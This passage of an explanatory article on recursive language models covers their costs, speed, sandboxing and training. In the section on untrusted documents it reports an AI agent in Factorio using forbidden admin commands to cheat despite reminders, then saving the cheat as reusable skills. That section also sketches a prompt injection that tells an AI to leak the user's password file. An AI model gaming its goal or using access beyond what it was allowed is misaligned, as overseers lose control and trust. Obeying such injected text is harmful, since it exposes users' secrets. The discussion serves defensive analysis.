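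On BrowseComp-Plus, compaction was cheaper than the depth-one RLM because GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries. Using the small model probably did little harm to the agent's score, since using GPT-5 as the summariser gave about the same score on a sample of 20 questions. The RLM without sub-calls was cheaper still. Adding sub-calls raised the number of correct answers from 132 to 137 out of 150 and added about $82 to the total bill, or roughly $16 for each extra correct answer. The depth-three RLM got 138 right at about half the cost of depth one. That saving is too large to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. It may arise because a called model with its own Python session can search its text instead of reading it all.

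The claim holds less well for Qwen3-Coder. On OOLONG-Pairs, it cost an average of $1.02 as an RLM, about 20 times the $0.05 it cost as a plain model, although the plain model's answers were nearly worthless.

### Why the average is higher than the median

Zhang and colleagues report that the median RLM run costs less than the median plain call to the same model, but the average run costs more. The average is raised by a few runs in which the model has trouble finding an answer and keeps working.

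Suppose plain calls on ten questions cost $0.14 each. With an RLM, nine of the questions cost $0.06, $0.07 and so on up to $0.14, and the tenth costs $3.10. The median RLM run costs about $0.11, less than a plain call, but the one expensive run raises the average to $0.40, nearly three times the price of a plain call. A user with one question will probably pay less with the RLM, but a company with a million questions will pay close to the average for each.

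These invented costs have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $0.90, similar to the $0.85 that Zhang and colleagues found for OOLONG at depth one. At depth two, the OOLONG average was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Costs can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation three times the average means that one or a few runs cost far more than the rest. Both figures would result if 49 of the 50 runs cost $0.64 each and one cost about $24, or if 47 cost $0.28 each and three cost about $14 each. Because so few runs account for so much of the total, the rise in the average from $0.43 at depth one could easily be chance.

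### Why runs are slow

In the software behind these experiments, Python waits for the reply to each sub-call before starting the next. In the OOLONG-Pairs run that found 8,515 pairs, waiting for the first eight labelling calls, at about 9.6 seconds each, took nearly all of the code's running time. Zhang and colleagues also blame sequential sub-calls for the extremely long running times at high percentiles, such as the 95th. Recursion adds waiting inside each call, which may help explain why Wang's DeepSeek runs took almost four times as long at depth two as at depth one.

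An RLM can be slower even when it processes fewer tokens, because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. In January 2026, Prime Intellect found that GPT-5-mini used far fewer tokens as an RLM on a needle-in-a-haystack test, with no sub-calls, and still took longer. The plain model used almost all its tokens for reading and could answer in a word, while the RLM had to write code to find the answer and more code to return it. The RLM was slower in every setting the company tried.

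### What parallel calls can save

If the sub-calls don't depend on each other, the code can prepare all the prompts first and send them together:

```python
prompts = ["How many of these questions are about places? "
           "Reply with a number only.\n" + p for p in pieces]
replies = llm_query_batched(prompts)
```

`replies` is a list in the same order as the prompts. Suppose `pieces` holds the 80 pieces of the 40-million-character archive, each call takes 10 seconds, and the root model needs four turns of 15 seconds to write its code. The running time then depends on how many calls run at once:

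| Calls at once | Waiting for sub-calls | Root model's turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 s | 60 s | 860 s |
| 8 | 100 s | 60 s | 160 s |
| 80 | 10 s | 60 s | 70 s |

Running 8 sub-calls at once, the number DSPy allows, saves most of the time. Running 80 at once instead of 8 makes the sub-calls finish ten times faster but cuts the total time by only a little more than half, because the root model has to read the result of one turn before it writes the next. A single slow reply also delays the whole batch, so if one of the 80 calls takes 40 seconds, the total in the last row becomes at least 100 seconds.

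Calls that need earlier answers can't run in parallel. The last two sub-calls in GPT-5's search for the beauty pageant winner took 6.3 seconds and couldn't have overlapped, because the second used the first one's reply. Linked reasoning problems can sometimes run partly in parallel. If each sub-problem takes 10 seconds, 20 of them in five layers of four would take 50 seconds instead of 200, because the four in each layer can run together. A single chain of 20 would still take 200 seconds.

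Parallel calls save time but not money, since the models process the same tokens. A faulty loop can also run up charges faster when its calls run in parallel. The RLM library's `max_concurrent_subcalls` setting limits how many batched calls to further RLMs run at once.

Prime Intellect's January version offered a similar function, `llm_batch`, but GPT-5-mini didn't always use it, and the model provider's service could limit the speed even when it did. The company also stopped any block of code after 120 seconds, which protects against inefficient code but leaves time for only 12 calls in sequence at 9.6 seconds each.

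### Prime Agent

A batched call still makes the root model wait for the whole batch. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent*, the launch page for a coding agent that the company released in August 2026, describes a way around this. Its `rlm` function starts a complete sub-agent and returns at once, before the sub-agent has done any work:

```python
a = await rlm("List the contracts in part1/ that mention "
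              "penalties. Message me when done.", name="first")
b = await rlm("List the contracts in part2/ that mention "
              "penalties. Message me when done.", name="second")
```

Here `await` waits only until the program accepts the task. The variables `a` and `b` hold references to the sub-agents, whose answers arrive later as messages. Meanwhile, the main agent can continue with other work or send a sub-agent new instructions. Each sub-agent has its own Python session and keeps its history after it replies, so the main agent can ask it a follow-up question without starting again. But the main agent still has to wait if its next step needs the list of contracts.

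The technical report *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the system with other agents that keep the document in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, Prime Agent scored 92.9 with Claude Opus 5, against 92.2 for Claude Code with the same model. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 91.1, against 89.5 for OpenAI's Codex. These gaps are much smaller than in the earlier tests, where the depth-one RLM scored 58.0 and Claude Code 6.5, so newer coding agents seem to have caught up on the RLM's best benchmark. Prime Agent's advantage was much larger with the open model GLM-5.2, at 87.4 against 55.6 for the agent Pi. The report gives no margins of error, and one OOLONG score for Codex is 0.500 on the launch page but 0.900 in the later technical report.

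To keep delegation from hiding costs, Prime Agent adds the usage of all sub-agents to that of the main agent.

### Limits on turns, time and spending

Zhang and colleagues say that "exploding sub-call costs" are a possible side effect of their method and that researchers have barely explored how best to prevent such problems. The limits available so far are simple counters.

The RLM client's default limits of 30 turns and one level of recursion do little to control spending, because a single turn can contain a loop with thousands of sub-calls. The library can also limit spending, total time and errors through `max_budget`, `max_timeout` and `max_errors`, but these are off unless the user sets them. According to *rlm qwen3 30b a3b v0.1*, which describes a model trained to work as an RLM, the training used none of these three limits, so the model did not learn to work within them during that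 training.

A spending limit would help most with the rare expensive runs. In the invented example, stopping each run at $0.50 would lower the ten-run total from $4.00 to $1.40, the same as the cost of ten plain calls. It might lose few correct answers, because the model tends to be struggling in the most expensive runs. But the limit has to suit the task. A $0.50 limit would probably stop many useful runs on BrowseComp-Plus, where the average run costs twice that. A spending limit also requires the price of each call, which many providers don't return. A token limit is more dependable with those providers.

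By default, DSPy limits a run to 20 turns and 50 sub-calls, counting each prompt in a batch as a separate call. If the code exceeds the sub-call limit, the model receives an error message and can finish the work in ordinary Python. Fifty calls would not cover the 80 pieces of the archive, and labelling the 3,182 questions of OOLONG query 212 would require at least 64 questions per call. The limit also doesn't restrict the length of each call. Fifty calls of 125,000 tokens each contain 6.25 million tokens, which would cost about $1.56 with GPT-5-mini before any output.

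Prime Agent can limit turns, tokens and elapsed time when it works unattended. A user can also supply a test that the work must pass before the agent may finish, such as a check that a program runs correctly. If the work fails the test, the agent receives the test's output and tries again until the work passes or the agent reaches one of the limits.

### Running code beside an untrusted document

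An RLM runs whatever code the root model writes, and the root model may have just read part of a document written by a stranger. Suppose one contract in a collection contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to open the user's password file and include the contents in its answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike a model that can only write text, a root model that obeyed could open the file with one line of Python.

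Keeping the document in a variable gives some protection against instructions hidden in it, because the root model reads only what its code prints, and a plain sub-call can't run code. But a sub-call that reads a hidden instruction may repeat it in its reply, which the root model may then print. At depth two or more, the model that reads the instruction can have its own Python session, so it may be able to run code itself.

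Instructions do not reliably stop a model from misusing its access. Prime Intellect had Prime Agent use Python to play Factorio, a factory-building game. The agent found that it could use the game's administrative commands to put resources directly into its machines. It did so despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, then saved the method as a set of reusable skills. The agent was pursuing a high score without any hidden instruction to cheat, and its code had access to commands that it should not have used. Prime Agent's access to files, the network and passwords likewise depends on the permissions of the system it runs on.

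### Where the code can run

The RLM library lets the user choose where to run the code:

| Setting | Where the code runs | What the documentation says |
|---|---|---|
| `local` (default) | Inside the RLM program itself | For development and trusted code, not production |
| `ipython` | In the same program or a separate one on the same computer | The separate program adds a strict time limit for each block of code |
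| `docker` | In a container on the same computer | For automated testing and repeatable runs |
| `modal` | On a temporary cloud machine | For production, untrusted code and sensitive data |
| `prime` | In Prime Intellect's cloud sandbox | A test version, with slow running times |

It also supports Daytona and E2B, two other services that run code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach.

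The default environment offers little protection. According to its documentation page, *LocalREPL*, it blocks Python functions such as `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, but allows `open`, so the model's code can read any file that the RLM program can read. The code also shares the program's memory and has no network isolation. The README calls this setting generally safe but warns of problems if malicious users can influence the prompts. In an RLM the document is part of the prompt, so an email or web page from a stranger is enough to create that risk.

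A Docker container has its own files, network settings and running programs. RLM's *REPL Environments*, an early page of the library's documentation, classes Docker as non-isolated because the container runs on the user's computer, but the later README calls it fully isolated. According to *DockerREPL*, the container installs two Python packages when it starts, so it can probably reach the internet by default. Code in the container can't freely read the user's other files, but it might be able to send the document elsewhere.

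*ModalREPL* recommends running code on a separate cloud machine if it comes from a model the user doesn't trust. That machine can't contact the user's computer directly, so the RLM program checks it for new sub-calls every tenth of a second. The wait between checks adds about 0.05 seconds per call on average, or 4 seconds for 80 calls in sequence. The default time limit of 600 seconds matters more, because 80 calls of 10 seconds each would take 800 seconds.

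DSPy treats the model's code as untrusted and by default runs it in a sandbox with no access to files or the network.

Even a strict sandbox has to allow sub-calls, because the models run outside it. A hidden instruction that can't reach the user's passwords could still change the answer or start thousands of paid calls, so a spending limit is useful even with a sandbox.

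## Training models to work this way

The models in the main experiments learned to work as RLMs from a system prompt alone. That was enough for GPT-5, but weaker models often write code that fails, submit a plan as the final answer, or make hundreds of sub-calls where ten would do. Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning models can reach their output token limit by thinking before a run finishes. Most of these mistakes are in managing the session, so a model could learn to avoid them without getting better at understanding text.

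### Why training can centre on the root model

One run can contain thousands of sub-calls, and training a model on all of them would take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sub-call is much like any other request, because the model gets a piece of text and a question about it. Developers already train models to answer such requests. Models have had less training in managing a Python session, which is the root model's job, so Zhang and colleagues train only on what the root model writes.

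This works only if the sub-calls are already reliable. If they mislabel a third of the questions, better code from the root model won't fix the total. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents on the delegated work. The agents pass sub-tasks to new copies of themselves, and the copies' runs earn partial rewards too.

The legal AI company Harvey trained only the root model for a task closer to ordinary work, reviewing a company's documents before a merger or acquisition. One review can involve up to 80 million tokens. Training raised the score of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from 29.9% to 63.0% on 50 document collections it had not trained on. The gain is too large to be noise, though Harvey ran the test itself and sells software for this work.

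### RLM-Qwen3-8B

The first model trained as an RLM was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM three times on each of 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of questions about long documents, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. Of these 2,250 runs, they kept the 1,072 that scored above zero and took more than one turn.

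They then made each turn a separate training example. In a five-turn run, for instance, the third example's input is the history through turn two, and its target is the root model's third reply. Fine-tuning makes the small model more likely to write that reply.

Qwen3-Coder had misused `FINAL` in 16% of the turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%. Zhang and colleagues repaired these mistakes with a script so that the small model wouldn't learn them. Other mistakes probably stayed in the data, because the runs were filtered only by final score and number of turns, and a run can reach a good answer after several wasted turns.

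Training took 300 steps and the equivalent of 48 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, outscored the untrained one by a median of 28.3% on the four main tests, none of which supplied training data. Both models ran as RLMs, so the gain reflects the training rather than the Python session. The gain is relative, so a rise from 25 points to 32 would count as 28%. Runs also became more than three times as fast because the model made better decisions and fewer mistakes.

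Zhang and colleagues add in the abstract that the trained model approaches plain GPT-5's performance on three long-context tasks. Plain GPT-5 is a weak baseline, since it scored almost nothing on two of the four main tests.

### Learning from a score

A model that imitates another model's runs also picks up that model's limits. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from its own attempts, which a program scores. GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the choices in the first and last attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If all four score 0, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

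Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the even smaller Qwen3-4B as an RLM on MRCRv2, a version of the repeated-request test MRCR. The training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two targets, but the model's score also rose on test inputs with nearly a million tokens and eight targets.

The result is less surprising if the model learned to search with code. Suppose the task is to find the *k*-th time that a user made a certain request:

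```python
hits = [m.start() for m in re.finditer(re.escape(request), context)]
print(context[hits[k - 1]:hits[k - 1] + 3000])
```

These two lines work equally well with two matches or eight, and with 60,000 tokens or a million. They make no sub-calls, so success on MRCRv2 is weak evidence that a model has learned to delegate.

### A small model trained to find evidence

On 13 May 2026, Daniel Kim and Rehaan Ahmad published an experiment in training a harder skill on alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers. According to Metavert's summary of their post, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to select evidence from groups of up to ten scientific papers. The same model wrote the root's code and answered the sub-calls.

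The untrained model scored zero, so reinforcement learning could not start from it. Kim and Ahmad first fine-tuned it on runs by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with about 100 times as many parameters, and then applied GRPO. Another language model graded the attempts against a list of criteria. The average score rose from 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.607 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored in the same setup. The small model took about 7 seconds per question, compared with more than 60 for Sonnet.

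Kim and Ahmad conclude that small models can learn RLM behavior that neither prompting nor imitation produces. But the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 was measured on the training set, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on new questions. The model also still needed a strategy prompt of about 1,500 tokens. One of alphaXiv's models from the imitation stage is public as *evidence-multi-rlm-sft-simplified-4b*, but it has no documentation.

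### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Training a model to delegate makes most sense if its individual calls are already good. *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, April 2026) proposes a much broader version of this idea. It suggests that current models are already good enough for the next leap in AI capabilities, and that the way people use them is holding them back.

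Zhang and Khattab give an example from the LongCoT reasoning benchmark in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. GPT-5.2 did much better on LongCoT-mini as an RLM with hints than it did alone, so the lower score understated what it could do. But some of the gain came from the people who wrote the hints.

A gain on one benchmark is weak evidence for a claim about AI in general. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor management. It becomes testable for a particular task if researchers can show that a model handles all the pieces and fails only on the whole.

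### Familiar pieces of an unfamiliar task

Zhang and Khattab made a more testable argument in July 2026, in a post titled *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. A harness is another name for a scaffold, and compositional generalisation means solving a new problem by combining skills learned on others. In *RLM Code*, shashikant86 summarises the argument as the claim that models can handle new tasks not only because they are larger or have trained on more data, but also because the harness controls what they see and how they divide the work. The newsletter writer maeste reported as the main result that training on short tasks carried over to tasks 8 to 32 times longer, and called it a formal proof, though the evidence is experimental. When the work became a full paper in November, with Souradip Chakraborty as a third author, "are" in the title was softened to "can be".

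A model trained on short versions of a task often fails on long ones, because a long prompt is unlike anything in its training data. Most agents have a similar problem even when the original prompt is short, since their history grows with every step. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab propose that a harness can avoid this by dividing the work so that the input to each call resembles the model's training data, even if the whole task is new. They call such a run "locally in-distribution".

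Suppose an RLM has to label questions of about 25 tokens each. A 32,000-token file has about 1,280 questions, which the RLM can label in 13 calls of up to 100 questions. A 256,000-token file has about 10,240 questions and needs 103 calls. The root model is given a larger number for the file's length, but it can write the same loop, and each sub-call still gets about 2,600 tokens, including instructions. A model that takes the whole file in its prompt has to process a prompt eight times as long.

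But familiar inputs don't guarantee a good final score. Suppose the sub-calls count one place question too many in the short file. If they make the same kind of mistake at the same rate in the long file, they will count about eight too many. Under OOLONG's scoring rule, the score would drop from 0.75 to 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, even though each call was as accurate as before.

### Training short and testing long

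To test the argument, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short tasks and tested it on longer ones of the same kind:

| Test | Training inputs | Test inputs | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 2 targets | 2 to 4 million tokens, 8 targets | 64 times |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000 to 1 million | 2 to 8 times |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
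| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 times |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 times |

The researchers trained four systems separately: the plain model, the coding agent Pi with the document in a file, an RLM, and a model with a Python session but no sub-calls. They trained the RLM only on the root's output, but trained Pi on the output of both its main agent and its sub-agents. The RLM's sub-calls went to the same model as the root, so training on the root's output could still change how the model answered them.

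The plain model often reached the highest scores on the short training tasks, but its scores on the long versions lagged behind. The RLM learned more slowly, and its long-input scores stayed close to its training scores. The argument predicts this pattern.

The RLM did better than the session without sub-calls on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, which require judgements about meaning. Sub-calls mattered less on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, where the session without them also did well on long inputs, because a short program can find a repeated request or follow links between nodes at any length. Some of the RLM's advantage may come from a limit on printed output. The program shortened the RLM's output but not the other system's, so the other system could fill its own context window by printing too much.

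The comparison with the plain model is least informative on MRCRv2. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally accepts 262,144 tokens, and the researchers used a technique called YaRN to extend this limit for longer inputs. At 4 million tokens, they had to extend it to about 15 times its normal length, so a failure could come from the extension as well as from poor generalisation. OOLONG is a better test because its 256,000-token inputs are close to the model's normal limit.

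### Moving to a new subject

The researchers also tested the systems on tasks that had a different subject from the training tasks but could be solved in roughly the same way. They trained the systems to classify general-knowledge questions in OOLONG and tested them on spam classification with inputs about four times as long. They also used two pairs of tasks from OBLIQ-Bench, both with collections of 300 documents. In one, they trained on finding texts with a similar writing style and tested on finding related mathematics problems. In the other, they trained on finding opinions in Twitter posts and tested on finding errors in transcripts of conversations with language models.

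The RLM was best at applying what it learned to new subjects in all three cases. The plain model improved about as much during training but did poorly on the new subjects. In the RLM, the root model can reuse a plan such as "send the documents to sub-calls in groups, then rank the replies", while the sub-calls handle the new subject. The sub-calls must already be good enough at mathematics or spam detection, because the root's training doesn't teach them those skills.

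To check that the root model really reused its plans, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab compared the text of its runs on test tasks with successful runs from training. One of their measures was weighted Jaccard similarity. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of times that token *i* appears in two runs, it equals

Σ min(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) / Σ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ).

Two identical runs score 1, and two runs with no tokens in common score 0. If one run contains `for` twice and `print` once, and the other contains each once, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

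On most tests, the systems that kept the document outside the context produced runs closer to their training runs than the plain model did. This is partly because code that loops over `context` looks the same whatever the document contains, while a direct answer about mathematics shares few words with one about prose style. Resembling the training runs didn't guarantee success. Pi reused methods from training on OOLONG, but some, such as writing out long lists by hand, failed on longer inputs.

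On tasks such as OOLONG, where the correct label for each entry is known, the researchers could also check the sub-calls directly. Sub-call accuracy was similarly high on training and test tasks. This is the best direct evidence for the argument because it doesn't depend on whether the whole task succeeded.

### What would count against the argument

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab use "in-distribution" loosely, for any prompt that a model can reasonably respond to. The argument would be circular if a correct reply were the only evidence that a prompt was familiar, so testing it requires separate measures of the root's plan and the sub-calls' accuracy. Repeated failures when the plan suited the new input and the sub-calls were accurate would count against the argument. So would success on long tasks by an RLM whose calls received inputs unlike those the model normally handles well.

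If a plain model could match one in a harness after more training, the practical case for harnesses would be weaker. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard neural networks can learn to combine skills when they are made larger and trained on more data. Their result comes from controlled tasks, not million-token documents, and it doesn't rule out that a harness achieves the same with less computing. To show that it does, researchers would have to give each system the same amount of computing. Comparing systems after the same number of training steps is not enough, because an RLM's practice runs include sub-calls, which use extra computing.

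Izzy Hurley of Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, tested whether a model that learns one way of combining results would also use it where it doesn't fit, for example by adding up counts that include the same item twice. Hurley (2026) found that the trained and untrained models made this mistake equally often in every run. The test was too small to settle much, since on the same 13 pairs of tasks, training lowered accuracy by 0.077 with one random seed and by 0.462 with another, which would be one pair and six pairs. Hurley also reports that another developer, Ben Burtenshaw, reproduced the positive transfer with Qwen3-4B.

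Sensitivity to the seed also matters for the November experiments, because they used a single fixed seed by default. The overall pattern holds across several tests, so it is more reliable than any one curve.

### When ordinary training doesn't carry over

The training tasks so far had solutions much like those of the test tasks. The researchers next took models trained on the six short tasks and tested them on the eight harder benchmarks from the earlier Qwen3.8-27B comparison. They also tried a second kind of training, on artificial tasks.

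| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average score | Qwen3.8-27B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no extra training | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B, imitation of runs on artificial tasks | Not tested | 58.5 |

Training on short tasks raised the weaker model's average score by 7 points, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark, LongReason, and the new average only matched the plain model's. The stronger model gained 2.4 points, mostly from the real-data part of OOLONG, which resembles one of the training tasks. Its scores fell slightly on three of the other benchmarks.

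The two models also learned different habits. After training, the weaker one relied more on code and made sub-calls in 36% of its runs, down from 50%. The stronger one averaged 214 sub-calls per run, up from 87. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever already earned each model points, which was not always a method that would work elsewhere.

### Practice on artificial tasks

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab propose surrogate harness training, in which the root model practises a suitable plan on an easier, artificial task.

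For each of the eight benchmarks, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 some public example tasks, separate from the test tasks, and several runs by the untrained RLM. Claude had to find a program that would let Qwen3.8-27B solve the benchmark, then build artificial tasks with different content that the same program would also solve. An RLM then solved these tasks with the program as a hint. The researchers used each task's own score and GPT-5-mini's judgement to decide which runs to keep.

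For three of the benchmarks, these practice runs used fake sub-calls. The artificial task came with correct answers to its own sub-tasks, and the program returned these instead of calling a model. This saved time and money, and the root model received the same kind of reply as from a real call. But the fake replies were always right, so the root model got no practice in detecting wrong ones.

The researchers collected 8,015 runs of the root model and, for LongReason, another 1,465 runs by sub-agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on these runs to produce RLM-27B, which averaged 58.5, 12.4 points (26.9%) higher than the untrained RLM.

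| | Untrained RLM | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Runs with at least one sub-call | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Runs that reached the 40-turn limit | 32.9% | 1.1% |
| Total tokens per run | 721,000 | 385,000 |

Nearly a third of the untrained model's runs reached the turn limit, so some of the gain in score after training may come from finishing within that limit rather than from learning a better plan.

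RLM-27B gained 31 points on LooGLE v2, 21 on CTC-Bench and 18 on ExpertLongBench, but only 1.7 on OBLIQ-Bench and 0.1 on BrowseComp-Plus. The three benchmarks with fake sub-calls were ExpertLongBench, OBLIQ-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus. The model still improved substantially on ExpertLongBench, so fake replies don't prevent learning, but they may suit some tasks better than others.

Claude designed the artificial tasks with the target benchmarks in mind. The test therefore shows that RLM-27B can apply a practised plan to new content, but not that it can invent a plan for a kind of task it wasn't trained for. The weak results from the short tasks suggest that this is much harder. The comparison also doesn't include a plain model or a Pi agent trained as carefully, so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on the RLM.

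Reinforcement learning on the same artificial tasks, without hints, reached an average of 52.9. It beat RLM-27B on four of the eight benchmarks but had a lower average and didn't make the runs much more efficient. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, offer one possible reason for the lower average. In their experiments, models wrote programs from basic operations. The models learned to combine operations by imitating good examples, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it. A handful of examples without shortcuts worked better than ten times as much data that allowed shortcuts. This explanation fits RLM-27B's higher average and Kim and Ahmad's need for an imitation stage. It fits less well with the earlier length tests, where reinforcement learning alone taught plans that worked on longer inputs.

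### Training a model to call another RLM

The last experiment in the November paper tests whether a model can use what it has learned as one step in a larger job. The researchers selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and the untrained RLM solved only 57.7% of the time. They then joined random sets of four into chains. The model had to solve each task to unlock the next, with two attempts at each.

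Both models normally worked through the whole chain in one session, so the history from earlier tasks stayed in the root model's context. The alternative was to solve one task and then start a new RLM for the rest, so that each task began with an empty history. The researchers tried to bring this about with a hint in the prompt, and separately by fine-tuning the models on artificial examples. The shares of 2,000 chains that each model solved completely were:

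| Model | No change | With a hint | After training to recurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

If RLM-27B solved each task as reliably in a chain as it did alone, it would complete at least 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the chains. It completed 55.2%, and the difference is how much it lost by doing all the tasks in one session. Training to recurse recovered more than half of that difference. The 90% estimate is probably a little high, because the researchers chose tasks on which RLM-27B had already done well, and some of those successes would have been luck.

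The hint made both models worse, so they needed practice as well as instructions. The same recursion training also lowered the untrained model's score. Starting a new RLM for each task helps only if that RLM can solve the task, and Qwen3.8-27B often couldn't.

The 22-point gain is better evidence for recursion beyond depth one than the GPT-5 scores, because with 2,000 chains the margin of error is only about 2 points. However, the chains suit recursion unusually well, because they divide neatly into separate tasks and the program confirms each correct answer before the next task begins. A Context Language Model, which can delete old text from its own context, might get much of the same benefit by clearing its history after every task.
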